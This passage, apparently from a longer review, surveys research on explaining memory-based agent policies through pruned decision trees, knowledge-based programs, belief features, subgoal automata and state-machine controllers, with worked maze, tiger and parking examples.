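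Some trees in the first set are still too large to read. The transition trees of intercept (N=7, R=1) are a ninth the size of its tables, but they have 9,778 leaves for five nodes, or almost 2,000 rules per node. At least one rule must involve 11 or more tests. Azeem and colleagues use size as a measure of clarity, and by that measure this controller is still unreadable. The controllers they explain in detail have far smaller trees, and they say that even those rules become an intuitive explanation only after a person has worked on them.

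### Cutting trees short

Azeem and colleagues say one advantage of trees is that they are easy to prune. A reader who wants a simpler account can ignore the lower layers and lose some precision. They keep all their own trees exact, though, and the maze shows why that may be wise.

Suppose we remove the second test from the transition tree of n0. When the way right is open, two of the three remaining observations make the controller switch, so we label the new leaf "switch". The shortened tree gets only one of the six rows wrong, the row for yellow.

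A mouse that starts in the right-hand column goes up to the cyan corner and then left to yellow cell 4. The controller should stay in n0 there, but with one test removed it switches to n1. In n1 the mouse goes right on yellow, so it returns to the cyan corner. The action table of n1 has no row for cyan, because the mouse was never supposed to be there in that node. The action tree still gives an action for cyan, which is to go down, so the mouse moves through the blue cells and ends in the trap. Two of the six starting cells are in the right-hand column, so a policy that always succeeded now fails a third of the time.

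The number of wrong rows is therefore a poor guide to the damage. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) measures the damage directly and produces a small tree whose value is guaranteed to be within a chosen amount ε of the best possible. The tool works with agents that can see the state of their environment and mostly don't need memory.

In their example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. Whatever direction it chooses, it has a 10 per cent chance of sliding south instead. An exact tree for the best policy has 33 tests and leaves. Many of these cover places the robot never visits under this policy. Leaving them out reduces the tree to 21 tests and leaves, and the robot does as well as before. If the robot may lose 0.001 of its chance of success, five are enough. With this smaller tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, right to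 the far edge and down. This is slightly worse than the best policy because the robot sometimes slides into an obstacle on its way up.

The tool looks for parts it can leave out in several ways:

- Before learning the tree, it drops states in which the choice of action makes no difference. It also drops states that the agent can't reach, and those where even the worst choices from then on would cost less than ε.
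- While learning, it can make a leaf before all the rows agree. The rows then vote on the result, and the tool can give more weight to states that the agent visits often or where a mistake would be costly.
- Afterwards, it tries replacing each of the lowest tests with a leaf. It computes the value of each resulting policy, keeps the change that does the least harm and repeats this until any further change would cost too much.

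A model checker computes the value of the final tree, so the tool can try risky cuts and undo them if they worsen that value too much. The weights also address the objection about importance, because the top test can now be the one that matters most for what actually happens to the agent.

Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 benchmarks, treating a tree with at most 15 tests and leaves as small enough to explain. With no loss allowed, 15 of the benchmarks had such a tree. Allowing a loss of one in a million raised the number to 28, and allowing ten thousand times as much, 0.01, raised it only to 30. A few benchmarks failed for numerical reasons when no loss was allowed, so the added freedom doesn't account for all of the jump from 15 to 28.

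Much of an exact tree's size comes from copying choices that don't matter. In one benchmark, a scheduler decides which of several competing processes runs next. The older version of the tool needed 171,373 tests and leaves to reproduce the computed policy, because it copied the solver's arbitrary decisions exactly. The new version needs a single leaf, because one simple rule is enough to guarantee that the process of interest reaches its goal.

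The small tree describes a policy that is as good as the original, or nearly so, but may behave differently. Danesh and colleagues' pruned machines have the same limitation. This difference doesn't matter if engineers run the small tree in place of the original policy, but someone who wants to know why an existing agent did something needs the exact tree.

The same approach could work for controllers with memory. An engineer can shorten a transition tree and compute the new chance of success as usual. Azeem and colleagues built their first set of controllers to reach the target with probability 1, so allowing any loss in that probability would give up the guarantee. But leaving out pairs of observations that never occur would not affect the guarantee, and their transition tables probably contain many of these pairs.

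Shortening a transition tree doesn't make its leaves clearer, because each leaf still contains only a node number. Kinská and colleagues face the same problem in tasks that require memory, such as picking up a package and then delivering it. For these, their tool outputs a separate automaton that tracks the memory, and the decision tree takes the automaton's current state as an additional input. They call it disputable whether such automata are self-explanatory when the task is complex, and suggest that future tools could use the meaning of each memory state.

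## The view that memory should be described as knowledge

Researchers who hold the knowledge view would replace the node numbers with statements about what the agent knows. In these terms, the maze policy takes four rules, and the mouse follows the first one that applies:

1. If it knows that it is in the middle column, it goes down.
2. If it knows that it is in the top row, left of the white cell, it goes right.
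3. If it knows that it is in the top row, right of the white cell, it goes left.
4. Otherwise, it goes up.

From each of the six starting cells, the mouse takes the same path as under the two-node controller. The first rule also gives the reason going down is safe, which n1's action table does not.

### Keeping track of a belief

To follow such rules, the agent has to work out what it knows from its history. It does this by maintaining a belief, a probability for each state of the environment. After taking action a and observing o, it replaces the old belief b with a new one, b′:

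```
b′(s′) = η · O(o | s′) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)
```

Here T is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and O is the probability of observing o in s′. The factor η makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The agent first predicts where its action has taken it, then gives more weight to the states that fit what it observes.

At the start, the mouse assigns probability 1/6 to each blue cell. If it goes up, it predicts that it will be in cell 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 or 8, with probability 1/6 each. If it then sees blue, only cells 6, 7 and 8 remain possible, with probability 1/3 each. If it sees green, it is certainly in cell 1.

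An agent with the right belief can act as well as one that remembers its whole history, because the history affects the best choice only through the belief. Policies can also be easier to state in terms of belief. In both versions of the tiger problem, the agent opens a door once the probability of a tiger behind it is below 5 per cent, and otherwise listens. The lead it needs depends on how well it hears. With the better hearing, a lead of two brings the probability down to 3 per cent. With the worse hearing, a lead of four leaves it at 7.8 per cent, so the agent needs a lead of five, which brings it down to 4.3 per cent. The rule doesn't mention counting because the belief update already takes account of what the agent has heard.

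### Programs that test knowledge

In *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains* (2020), Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues study knowledge-based programs, a type of policy that computer scientists first developed for distributed systems. These programs have sequences, if-then-else branches and while loops, like ordinary code, but all their conditions are about what the agent knows. The basic version ignores probabilities and treats a belief as the set of states the agent considers possible. The agent knows a statement if it is true in all of these states.

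A condition can therefore be "the agent knows that component 2 works" but not "component 2 works", because the agent may be unable to tell whether the component works. Lang and Zanuttini point out in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* that an agent always knows that a statement is either true or false, but may not know which.

The main example is a program for repairing a system with three components. The agent can test a component or replace it:

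```
while the agent does not know that every component works:
    let i be the first component that it does not know to work
    if it does not know that i is broken: test i
    if it now knows that i is broken: replace i
```

(The loop that Zanuttini and colleagues print covers only components whose condition the agent does not know, so it would skip any that the agent already knows to be broken. The version above produces the run they describe.)

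Suppose the agent starts with two facts. Component 1 works exactly when 2 and 3 both work, and components 1 and 2 do not both work. If component 1 worked, component 2 would work too, which contradicts the second fact. So component 1 is broken, and at least one of the other two is broken as well. If component 2 turns out to work, the run goes like this:

| Action | What may be broken afterwards |
|---|---|
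| (start) | 1 and 2, or 1 and 3, or all three |
| replace 1 | 2, or 3, or both |
| test 2, which works | 3 |
| replace 3 | nothing |

If the test shows that component 2 is broken, the agent replaces it, tests component 3 and replaces that too if necessary.

In the run above, the agent replaces component 3 without testing it. In a controller, this would be an arrow from "test 2" to "replace 3", and the reader would have to work out why. The controller would also work only from this starting knowledge, whereas the four-line program works from any.

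The contrast is similar in Minesweeper. Zanuttini and colleagues consider a position on a four-by-three board with two mines, where twelve layouts of the mines are possible. An ordinary policy for this position takes about thirty nodes. Their program repeats one instruction for each square: if the agent knows that the square has no mine, click it. The program works from any position that a player can solve without guessing.

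### Shorter programs, slower decisions

In theory, knowledge-based programs and ordinary policies can solve the same problems. Zanuttini and colleagues show that if any policy is sure to reach a goal within a fixed number of steps, so is some knowledge-based program without loops. The program might not copy the policy exactly, because it has to respond in the same way to two observations that leave the agent with the same knowledge, but it still reaches the goal. Conversely, software can unfold every knowledge-based program into an ordinary policy.

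But the length can change enormously. Zanuttini and colleagues prove this with a series of puzzles built from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. Each puzzle has a hidden formula over n true/false variables. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x1 or x2 or not x5", and it is true if every clause is true. The agent can't see the variables' starting values, but it can check whether a given clause is in the formula and set a variable to true or false.

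Before a deadline, the agent must declare the formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable. It may declare "satisfiable" only if the variables currently make the formula true. It may declare "unsatisfiable" only if their starting values did not. A short program solves the puzzle:

1. Check every possible clause.
2. If the agent knows that the formula is false, declare "unsatisfiable" and stop.
3. Otherwise, go through the variables in order. If the agent considers it possible that this variable and the formula are both true, set the variable to true. If not, set it to false.
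4. Declare "satisfiable".

This works because the agent knows nothing about the starting values except through the formula. It considers the formula possibly true exactly when some combination of values would make it true. Each setting in step 3 keeps at least one such combination available. The program's length depends mainly on the number of possible clauses, which is 32 for four variables and 960 for ten.

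Now suppose there were also a short controller for every n. Anyone could use it to find out quickly whether a formula is satisfiable, by answering its queries about the clauses until it makes a declaration. The declaration would always be right. If the controller declared a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, it would do the same when the starting values made the formula true, since it can't observe those values, and it would then fail the puzzle.

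Short controllers would therefore make 3-SAT easy, given one precomputed aid for each number of variables. Computer scientists widely believe that no such aids exist (the assumption is written NP ⊄ P/poly). If they are right, the controllers must grow faster than any polynomial in n, which Zanuttini and colleagues describe as an exponential gap. The same argument applies to every kind of policy that lets the agent compute its next action quickly. A table with one action per belief is even larger, and this can be proved without the assumption. Every formula leads to a different belief, so with four variables the table needs more than 4 billion entries.

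The result concerns particular families of problems, and for others a controller may be much shorter than a program in this basic language. The program is short here because it leaves the agent to solve 3-SAT at run time, in step 2, whereas an agent with a controller only looks up a row. Zanuttini and colleagues consider this acceptable for many uses, because modern solvers are fast. They also suggest sending a short program to an exploring robot, which could unfold it into an explicit policy before setting off.

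Their paper also gives a good reason not to assume that conditions about knowledge make a program clear. They construct a program that takes no observations and runs for 2^(2^n) − 1 steps (more than 4 billion for n = 5), although its length grows only polynomially with n. The program adds states to the agent's belief and removes them in a fixed order, so that the agent's uncertainty serves as a counter. All its conditions are about knowledge, but a reader learns nothing useful about the environment from them.

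### Conditions on probabilities

An agent with unreliable sensors may never become certain of anything, so knowledge in the strict sense is no help to it. *Probabilistic Knowledge-Based Programs* (Lang and Zanuttini, 2015) therefore allows conditions such as "the probability of a tiger behind door 1 is at most 0.1".

In their example, there are tigers behind two of five doors and a princess behind one of the others. The agent can listen at any door except the fifth. If there is a tiger behind the door, the agent hears it half the time, and it never hears a tiger that isn't there. Under the program, the agent first listens once at each of the four doors. It then keeps listening at the door least likely to hide a tiger, and opens a door once the probability of a tiger behind it is 0.1 or less.

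Each door starts with a probability of 0.4. Silence at door 1 lowers that door's probability to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25 and raises the others to about 0.44. One possible run continues like this:

| What the agent hears | Door 1 | Door 2 | Door 3 | Door 4 | Door 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| silence at door 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| silence at door 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
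| a roar at door 3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| silence at door 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| silence at door 1 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| silence at door 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The agent then opens door 1. The program's author never had to calculate any of these numbers.

Lang and Zanuttini intend the language for experts who want to write a policy themselves and have software verify it, for example when lives or an expensive spacecraft are at stake. Choosing an action takes even more computation than in the version without probabilities, but some agents have time for it. Lang and Zanuttini give the example of the Mars rover Curiosity, which moves at about 150 metres an hour.

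They also show how to translate the output of common POMDP solvers into this language. These solvers typically produce lists of weights, where each list belongs to an action and has one weight per state. The agent multiplies each weight by the probability of its state, adds up the results for each list, and takes the action whose list has the highest total. The translated program isn't much longer than the lists, but its conditions compare the same weighted sums, so it is no easier to read, unlike the tiger program, which is clear because a person chose its conditions.

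### Redescribing a policy that a solver has found

Laforest and colleagues try to find readable conditions automatically. They start with a policy from a solver and redescribe it using what they call epistemic features. Each feature is the probability, under the agent's current belief, that a simple statement about the environment is true. A value of 1 means the agent knows the statement is true.

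One of their examples is a grid with a treasure and a monster called the Wumpus. The agent can smell whether the Wumpus is in a neighbouring cell. In one situation, smelling it raises the value of "the Wumpus is at (0,1)" from 1/3 to 1. The value of "the treasure is at (1,0)" rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because the treasure can't share a cell with the Wumpus.

The statements are built from yes/no variables joined by "and" or by "or", possibly with some of them negated. The number of variables in a statement is its width. To see why width matters, take an environment with two bits, x and y, and a reward whenever they are equal. The agent can check whether they are equal, flip x, or do nothing. It can be in three situations:

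| The agent's knowledge | Probability that x = 1 | Probability that y = 1 | Probability that both are 1 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | check |
| x and y differ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | flip x |
| x and y are equal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | do nothing |

The features of width 1 have the same values in all three rows, so no rule based on them could determine when the agent should flip x. The feature "both are 1" has width 2 and separates the rows. In general, a set of features can express a policy if beliefs with the same feature values always share at least one acceptable action.

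The full procedure has four steps:

1. Solve the POMDP and collect the beliefs that the agent can reach, up to 100 steps ahead in the experiments.
2. Calculate the features for each belief.
3. Look for groups of beliefs that have the same values but no acceptable action in common. If there are any, allow wider features and return to step 2.
4. Fit a decision tree or a linear rule that gives an acceptable action for every belief collected.

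A linear rule gives each action a weight for each feature, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum. A high weight means that the feature favours that action. A tree always exists once the features pass the test in step 3, but a linear rule may not exist.

The tree for the two bits tests the probability that both are 1. If it is zero, the agent flips x. If it is above zero but at most 1/4, the agent checks. Otherwise, the agent does nothing. This is correct, but a person would say "check whether the bits are equal, and flip x if they are not". The features don't include "x equals y" because it is neither a plain "and" nor a plain "or", so the tree has to use another probability instead. Laforest and colleagues acknowledge that systematically generated features may not be the most informative or the easiest to interpret.

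Allowing longer statements would help, but the number of features grows quickly. With 20 variables, there are 40 features of width 1, counting negations, and 19,800 of width up to 3. If the width equals the number of variables, the features can express any policy, but they then amount to the probability of every state.

Laforest and colleagues tested versions of Wumpus, Minesweeper, Mastermind and a task in which a rover collects rocks. Features of width 1 were enough for all the problems except 0.72 per cent of the Mastermind ones, and features of width 2 were enough for those. The trees tended to get smaller when there were more features to choose from, and they used only a few of the features.

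Finite-state controllers for the same policies seemed to be the most compact overall. Trees with features of width up to 3 and no negations were about the same size, but smaller on Minesweeper. All the problems were small, with at most a few hundred reachable beliefs.

The comparison also favours the trees in one respect, because it counts only nodes. A tree needs a model of the environment to update the belief, while a controller runs without one. Anyone using a tree to predict the agent's next action from its observations has to do the same updates.

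Others use simpler descriptions for narrower purposes. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, in *Policy Interpretation for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, fit logical rules to parts of a planner's behaviour instead of the whole policy. The rules in *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs* (Meli, 2025) guide other planners, and they helped even on larger grids than the ones they were learned from. This suggests that such rules can capture something general about a task, but it doesn't show that people find them clear.

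The evidence for readability is thin. Zanuttini and colleagues admit that their claim is "not formally provable" and refer readers to the repair program. Laforest and colleagues write that they "think" their features make policies more interpretable. Neither paper tests its claim on people.

### Does the agent have these beliefs?

Laforest and colleagues use a solver that chooses actions based on belief, so it is fair to describe its policy in terms of belief. But a controller that comes from a recurrent network may never have calculated a belief.

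Some evidence suggests that such networks learn something similar. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained networks on several small tasks and measured how much information their memory vectors contained about the correct belief. During training, the vectors gained information about variables that matter for the task and lost information about those that don't. Networks whose memory contained more information about the correct belief also tended to earn more reward. So it may be reasonable to describe a trained network's memory as knowledge of the relevant variables. But the measure shows only that the information is present, not how the network uses it.

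Engineers could instead design the memory to represent a belief. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the hidden memory of a recurrent network with two parts, one for what the agent believes and one for how uncertain it is. Both parts are learned, so labeling them "belief" and "uncertainty" doesn't guarantee that their contents match the true probabilities.

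*The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) defines a machine's knowledge by how its internal state correlates with the environment, regardless of what the machine calculates. On this definition, a controller in a given node knows whatever is true in every environment state in which it could be in that node. An engineer with a model can compute in advance what the controller knows in each node.

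In the maze, a mouse about to act in n1 is always in cell 1, 2, 3, 7 or 10, so it knows it is not in the right column. If it also sees blue, it knows it is in the middle column. In m1, the corresponding node of the alternative controller, the mouse knows instead that it is not in the left column.

This knowledge can be less than the history implies. A mouse that has just come down from the white cell must be in cell 7, but n1 and the colour blue narrow its position only to cell 7 or cell 10. If we described the controller using the full belief, the description would include facts that the controller's memory no longer holds. We might also be unable to describe the controller this way, since it can act differently in two nodes even when the belief is the same.

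Labelling the nodes in this way also has the practical advantage that the agent runs the controller as before and needs no model while it acts. An agent that depends on belief updates can get stuck when the model is wrong. In the earlier case where the mouse mistakes cell 8 for the green corner, a mouse that tracks its belief becomes certain that it is in cell 1, tries to go right and then sees blue. This is impossible under the model, so every state gets probability zero and the update formula is undefined. The two-node controller still has an action for blue, although that action is fatal. Laforest and colleagues plan to combine the two approaches by adding epistemic features to finite-state controllers.

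## The view that each state should have a named goal from the start

Laforest and colleagues put a finished policy into words. Other researchers restrict a controller's form before training, so that its nodes have goals, or its switches have conditions, in terms people already understand. The argument for this is that purposes are hard to recover afterwards, as with the grid robot whose nodes contain only "west" or "south". Most of these researchers mainly want agents that learn faster or cope better with new situations, and treat readability as a bonus.

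### Arrows that carry subgoals

In *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2019) label every arrow of a machine with a formula about named events. In their running example, an agent moves around a grid of offices. It knows its position but can't tell from that whether it is carrying coffee. When it steps on certain cells, it observes an event such as "coffee", "office" or "decoration". Its task is to fetch coffee and take it to the office without breaking a decoration by stepping on it.

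The automaton for this task has four nodes, two of which end the episode:

| From | To | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| u0 | u1 | coffee and not office |
| u0 | success | coffee and office |
| u0 | failure | decoration and not coffee |
| u1 | success | office |
| u1 | failure | decoration and not office |

The agent stays in its node when none of the formulas is true. The second row is for grids where the coffee and the office share a cell. A short run looks like this:

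| Move | Event | Node afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | u0 |
| left | coffee | u1 |
| right | none | u1 |
| down | none | u1 |
| down | office | success |

Nodes u0 and u1 each have a sub-policy, which gives a move for every position. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe the agent as following a sub-policy to make a formula on an outgoing arrow true, and stopping as soon as any of these formulas is true. In u1, "office" is therefore both the goal and the reason for leaving. The formula on the arrow into u1 also shows that an agent in u1 remembers picking up coffee.

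The formulas still need some interpretation. Stepping on a decoration also ends the sub-policy, but it is not a goal. The words "not office" in the first row aren't part of the goal either. They only prevent the first two formulas from being true at once. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, ignore such negations when they compare subgoals, because the negated part is usually not the important one.

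Giving each node a named goal can also require more nodes. In the cheese maze, a designer could use three nodes, with the goals "reach the green corner or the white cell", "reach the white cell" and "reach the cheese". The mouse switches to the second goal only from the green corner. It follows the same paths as with the two-node controller, whose n1 combines the second and third goals and so has no single goal.

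### Learning the automaton from experience

People don't have to draw the automaton themselves. The agent records the events of each episode as a trace and notes whether the episode ended in success, failure or neither. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, then looks for the smallest automaton that classifies every trace correctly. For the coffee task, this might go as follows:

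1. The agent wanders about until it happens to succeed, having observed first coffee and then the office. A single arrow from u0 to success, labelled "office", is enough to fit this trace.
2. The agent later reaches the office without coffee. The automaton moves to success, but the episode continues. ILASP replaces the label with "coffee".
3. The agent picks up coffee, and again the episode continues. No single formula about coffee and the office fits all three traces, so the method adds a node.

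The agent keeps using an automaton until a trace contradicts it. If some automaton of the permitted form fits the task, such contradictions can occur only a finite number of times.

In the 2019 experiments, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained the agent on 100 random grids, with 20,000 episodes on each, and repeated everything ten times. Agents that had to learn the automaton did about as well as agents that received it in advance. The coffee task took an average of 6.6 traces and half a second of computing time. A version in which the agent also delivers mail took 34.5 traces and 43 seconds.

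Furelos-Blanco and colleagues later tried more tasks, running each 20 times. The table shows averages over the runs that finished. A run failed if a single search for an automaton took more than two hours. The node counts include the final nodes.

| Task | Nodes | Traces needed | Computing time | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 4 | 9 | 0.4 seconds | 0 |
| Deliver coffee and mail | 6 | 29 | 19 seconds | 0 |
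| Visit four places in order | 6 | 55 | 163 seconds | 0 |
| Make a plank (2 steps) | 3 | 4 | 0.2 seconds | 0 |
| Get gold (4 steps) | 6 | 31 | 61 seconds | 0 |
| Make a bed (4 steps) | 7 | 37 | 36 minutes | 5 |
| Get a gem (5 steps) | 8 | 117 | 103 minutes | 9 |

The computation required grows steeply with the number of nodes, so in practice the method is limited to machines with a handful of nodes, which are also the easiest for people to read.

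### Where the events come from

The formulas are readable because someone has already decided that "coffee" and "office" are events and told the agent how to recognise them. The choice of events also affects learning, as ILASP found the automata 92 per cent faster when Furelos-Blanco and colleagues supplied only the events relevant to the coffee-and-mail task.

Even with good events, the smallest automaton may leave out a subgoal. If the only way to the office leads past the coffee, the agent never reaches the office without coffee, so "office" alone fits every trace. The automaton then classifies episodes correctly but doesn't show the reader that the coffee matters. If the events include "task completed", a single arrow with that label fits every task and shows none of its subgoals. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use many different grids partly to avoid such gaps.

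In newer work, AI models do some of the designer's job by helping to build reward machines, which are similar automata whose arrows also give rewards. *ARM-FM* (2025) describes a system that turns a task description in ordinary language into a reward machine with subgoals such as collecting keys and opening doors. *RM-VLM* (2026) also starts from such descriptions and connects the resulting machine to what the agent sees. This saves work, but someone still has to check that the model chose the right events and recognises them reliably.

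### Whether a sub-policy pursues its label

The formula on an arrow describes the task. It may also describe what the agent is doing, depending on how the agent learns its sub-policies. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compare two ways of learning them.

In the first, the agent learns a separate sub-policy for each arrow and gets a reward whenever it makes that arrow's formula true. Another learned policy chooses which arrow to pursue. In the second, called QRM, the agent has one sub-policy per node and gets a reward only for completing the whole task. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues state that a QRM sub-policy is not aimed at satisfying any particular formula. It may lead the agent to different subgoals in different parts of the grid.

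Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 12 from the office, and another is 5 steps from the agent and 4 from the office. A sub-policy trained only to get coffee goes to the nearer machine, and the whole trip takes 15 steps. Under QRM, the agent goes to the other machine and needs only 9. When the values fit in a table, QRM is guaranteed to find an optimal policy eventually, while training each sub-policy only for its own goal often can't. The label "get coffee" accurately describes a sub-policy trained this way, but the training may lead to a longer route. Under QRM, the label is still true, but it doesn't explain why the agent didn't use the nearer machine.

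In practice, separate goals often helped. The first method usually learned faster, and it did better in a game where the agent has to touch moving balls in a given order of colours. When ILASP changes the automaton, the first method can still use what it has learned, such as a sub-policy for "coffee", whereas the QRM agent has to start again.

Neither method makes the sub-policies readable. In the ball game, each is a neural network with four hidden layers. The label shows what the designers rewarded, but the network may have learned to reach the red ball only in the situations used in training. Nobody could tell this from the automaton. With the first method, a learned policy also chooses between two arrows, and its output doesn't include reasons for the choice.

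### Switching on sensor readings

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, restrict the actions as well as the switches. Each node contains a simple rule, such as a constant action, and the switching conditions compare sensor readings with thresholds. One of their machines drives a car out of a tight parking space:

| Node | Action | Switching conditions |
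|---|---|---|
| m1 | forward, steering left | to m2 when the gap in front is at most 0.31; to m3 when the sideways position is at most −1.13 |
| m2 | backward, steering right | to m1 when the gap behind is at most 0.33 |
| m3 | forward, steering right | stop when the car's angle is at most 1.58 |

The car alternates between m1 and m2 until it has moved far enough to the left to get out, and then straightens. (An angle of 1.58 radians is about 90 degrees, which is parallel to the lane.) The machine works for a tighter space because the car goes back and forth more times.

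The reasons for switching are completely explicit here, but the goals are less so. In m1, the car ends up close to the car in front because it runs out of room, not because that is the goal. The goal of the shuttling appears on a different arrow, the one to m3, and the reader has to work out how the three nodes achieve it together.

Such machines are hard to learn directly, because a small change in a threshold can change the whole sequence of switches. Inala and colleagues therefore alternate between two programs, a teacher and a student:

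1. For each of several starting positions, the teacher uses a model of the car's motion to compute a good sequence of actions, each with a fixed duration.
2. The student builds one machine that imitates all the sequences. It estimates which parts of them belong to the same node, fits an action to each node and searches for a short condition for each switch, trying each sensor with the best threshold it can find.
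3. The teacher computes new sequences, this time favouring those that the student's machine would be likely to produce. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.

In symbols, with τ for a sequence and λ for the weight on reward:

```
teacher: for each starting position, maximise  λ · reward(τ) + log p(τ | machine)
student: maximise  Σ log p(τ | machine)
```

During learning, the actions and thresholds are slightly random, so each sequence has a probability p. The teacher's second term matters because good solutions for two starting positions may have nothing in common, in which case no small machine can imitate both. In one example with two starting positions, the teacher's sequences scored 0, the best possible, from the start. The student's machine scored −0.30 and −0.36 in the first round and −0.15 and −0.04 in the second.

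Inala and colleagues tested the machines, which had two to four nodes, under harder conditions than those used in training. The car trained with 12 to 13.5 metres between the parked cars and was tested with 11 to 12. In another task, the agent trained by balancing a pole for 5 seconds and then had to balance one twice as long for 300 seconds. The machines succeeded in every test run in four of the six main tasks. In the other two, a quadcopter sometimes crashed near the end of an obstacle course twice as long as in training. Neural networks mostly did well in training, but they also coped with the harder conditions in only two of the tasks.

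To show that the parking machine was interpretable, Inala and colleagues edited it by hand. They increased the steering angle in m1 to its maximum and let the car come closer to its neighbours before switching, which improved its path. There is no straightforward way to edit a neural network like this. But Inala and colleagues had designed the method, so their edits don't show that others could do it as easily.

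The restrictions can make the machine perform worse. In one additional task, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The machine took about 70 per cent longer than the neural network under training conditions, and about 35 per cent longer under the harder ones. But in another additional task, with a two-link arm, the machine was about 30 per cent faster than the network under the harder conditions. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* counts state machines among the "limited policy representations" it tries to replace with more flexible programs. Inala and colleagues recommend their method only where a few nodes are enough, since the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of nodes. The switching conditions, like the tests in a decision tree, also need meaningful variables, and all these tasks have at most ten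 sensor readings, each with an obvious meaning.

### Named nodes without reasons for switching

Many recent agents based on language models also have named nodes. *MATA* (Cai, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about images. Three of the system's nodes are agents with written job descriptions. "Specialized" does quick perception tasks, "Oneshot" writes and runs a single program, and "Stepwise" writes and runs programs one step at a time. Three more nodes are for starting, finishing and handling failures. The agents also share a growing log of their work, so the system remembers much more than which node it is in.

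A reader of the log can see which agents ran and what each produced, but not why the system chose them. A language model picks the next node, except when an error sends the system to the failure node. The model receives the question, the log and the names of the available nodes, and is prompted only for a name. Its training examples contain no reasons either. Cai and colleagues created the 90,854 examples by trying nearly every sequence of nodes up to a fixed length and labelling each situation with the choice that led to the best final score.

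They argue that people can't easily write rules for these choices, because all three agents can attempt any question and it is unclear in advance which will do best. The trained model chooses better than the alternatives they tested. On GQA, a set of questions about images, the system was 57.1 per cent accurate when the choices were random, 58.5 per cent when an untrained language model made them, and 64.9 per cent when the trained one did.

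However, this comparison doesn't include hand-written rules for the same agents. The nearest substitute is NAVER, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, which uses hand-written rules. On four tests of finding a described object in an image, NAVER scored 96.2, 92.8, 91.6 and 75.4 per cent, and MATA, trained on all the data, scored 96.3, 93.8, 90.7 and 77.3. The systems differ in other ways too, but these results give little reason to think that readable switching conditions must make a system much less accurate on this kind of task.

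### Agents with written switching conditions

In other recent agents, each switch has a reason, stated with varying precision. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent that runs engineering simulations. It generates a step, moves to "verification" and, if a check fails, moves on to "refinement". In *HEXIS* (2026), software compiles an agent's instructions into a machine whose arrows have conditions on named variables. A language model working in a node receives only that node's instructions and a declared list of variables, so a reader knows everything its answer can depend on. But in some nodes the model chooses a label from a fixed list, and its reason for the choice can remain hidden even if the condition that uses the label is exact.

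*Memory-Augmented State Machine Prompting* (2025) uses looser conditions for an agent that plays strategy games. Its nodes have names such as "aggressive", and it switches between them based on plain-language conditions, such as "when resources exceed threshold", which a language model interprets. Nobody has to write a rule for every case, but the reader can't tell exactly when the agent will switch. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a language model has to quote the written criterion for each node, cite evidence, and then decide whether the agent has met the criterion. People can check these statements against the record, although the evidence the model cites may not be what determined its decision.

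Designers can also combine fixed rules with a language model. *SHERPA* (2025) lets either one choose the next node, and in *UFO3* (2025) a model can handle ordinary progress while rules handle errors and timeouts. A diagram of such a system would be more informative if it marked which arrows follow rules and which the model chooses.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) objects that the structure of such agents is fixed before they start work. If an agent meets something that its nodes cannot represent, it has no suitable node to move to. Subgoal automata are somewhat more flexible, because ILASP can replace the automaton after an episode that doesn't fit. But ILASP can only build the new one from events that someone has already named.

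## Whether a smaller representation is easier to understand

Most researchers who work on controllers use a representation's size to measure how explainable it is. Bork et al. count nodes, while Azeem et al. and Kinská et al. count tests and leaves. *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (2025) gives small decision trees as its example of policies that are easy to interpret. Hardly any of this work involves readers, so evidence from people has to come mostly from neighbouring fields.

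### Why researchers count

A count is easy to compute, and two research groups will get the same number for the same tree. A program such as Kinská and colleagues' tool can also use it to compare many candidate trees, too many to test on people.

Size clearly matters at the extremes. A person can check a tree with three leaves by eye, but nobody will read the thousands of leaves of the "intercept" controller.

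Azeem and colleagues call size a "practical proxy" for explainability and cite a 2025 workshop paper by Verma and Shah in support. They rely on it only for individual trees. They have doubts about using it for a whole controller, because the agent's behaviour changes each time the controller switches nodes. Their test for a whole controller is whether a person reaches the moment of "aha, now I see". They admit that this test is subjective, and nobody else took it.

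### What a count misses

Some tests make a tree small without making it clear. Suppose a tree could test whether an observation is one of those that trigger the switch. Any transition table with two possible next nodes would then shrink to one test and two leaves, and the reader would learn nothing. A small graph can be just as unhelpful, as with the three-node Pong machine, whose nodes nobody could name.

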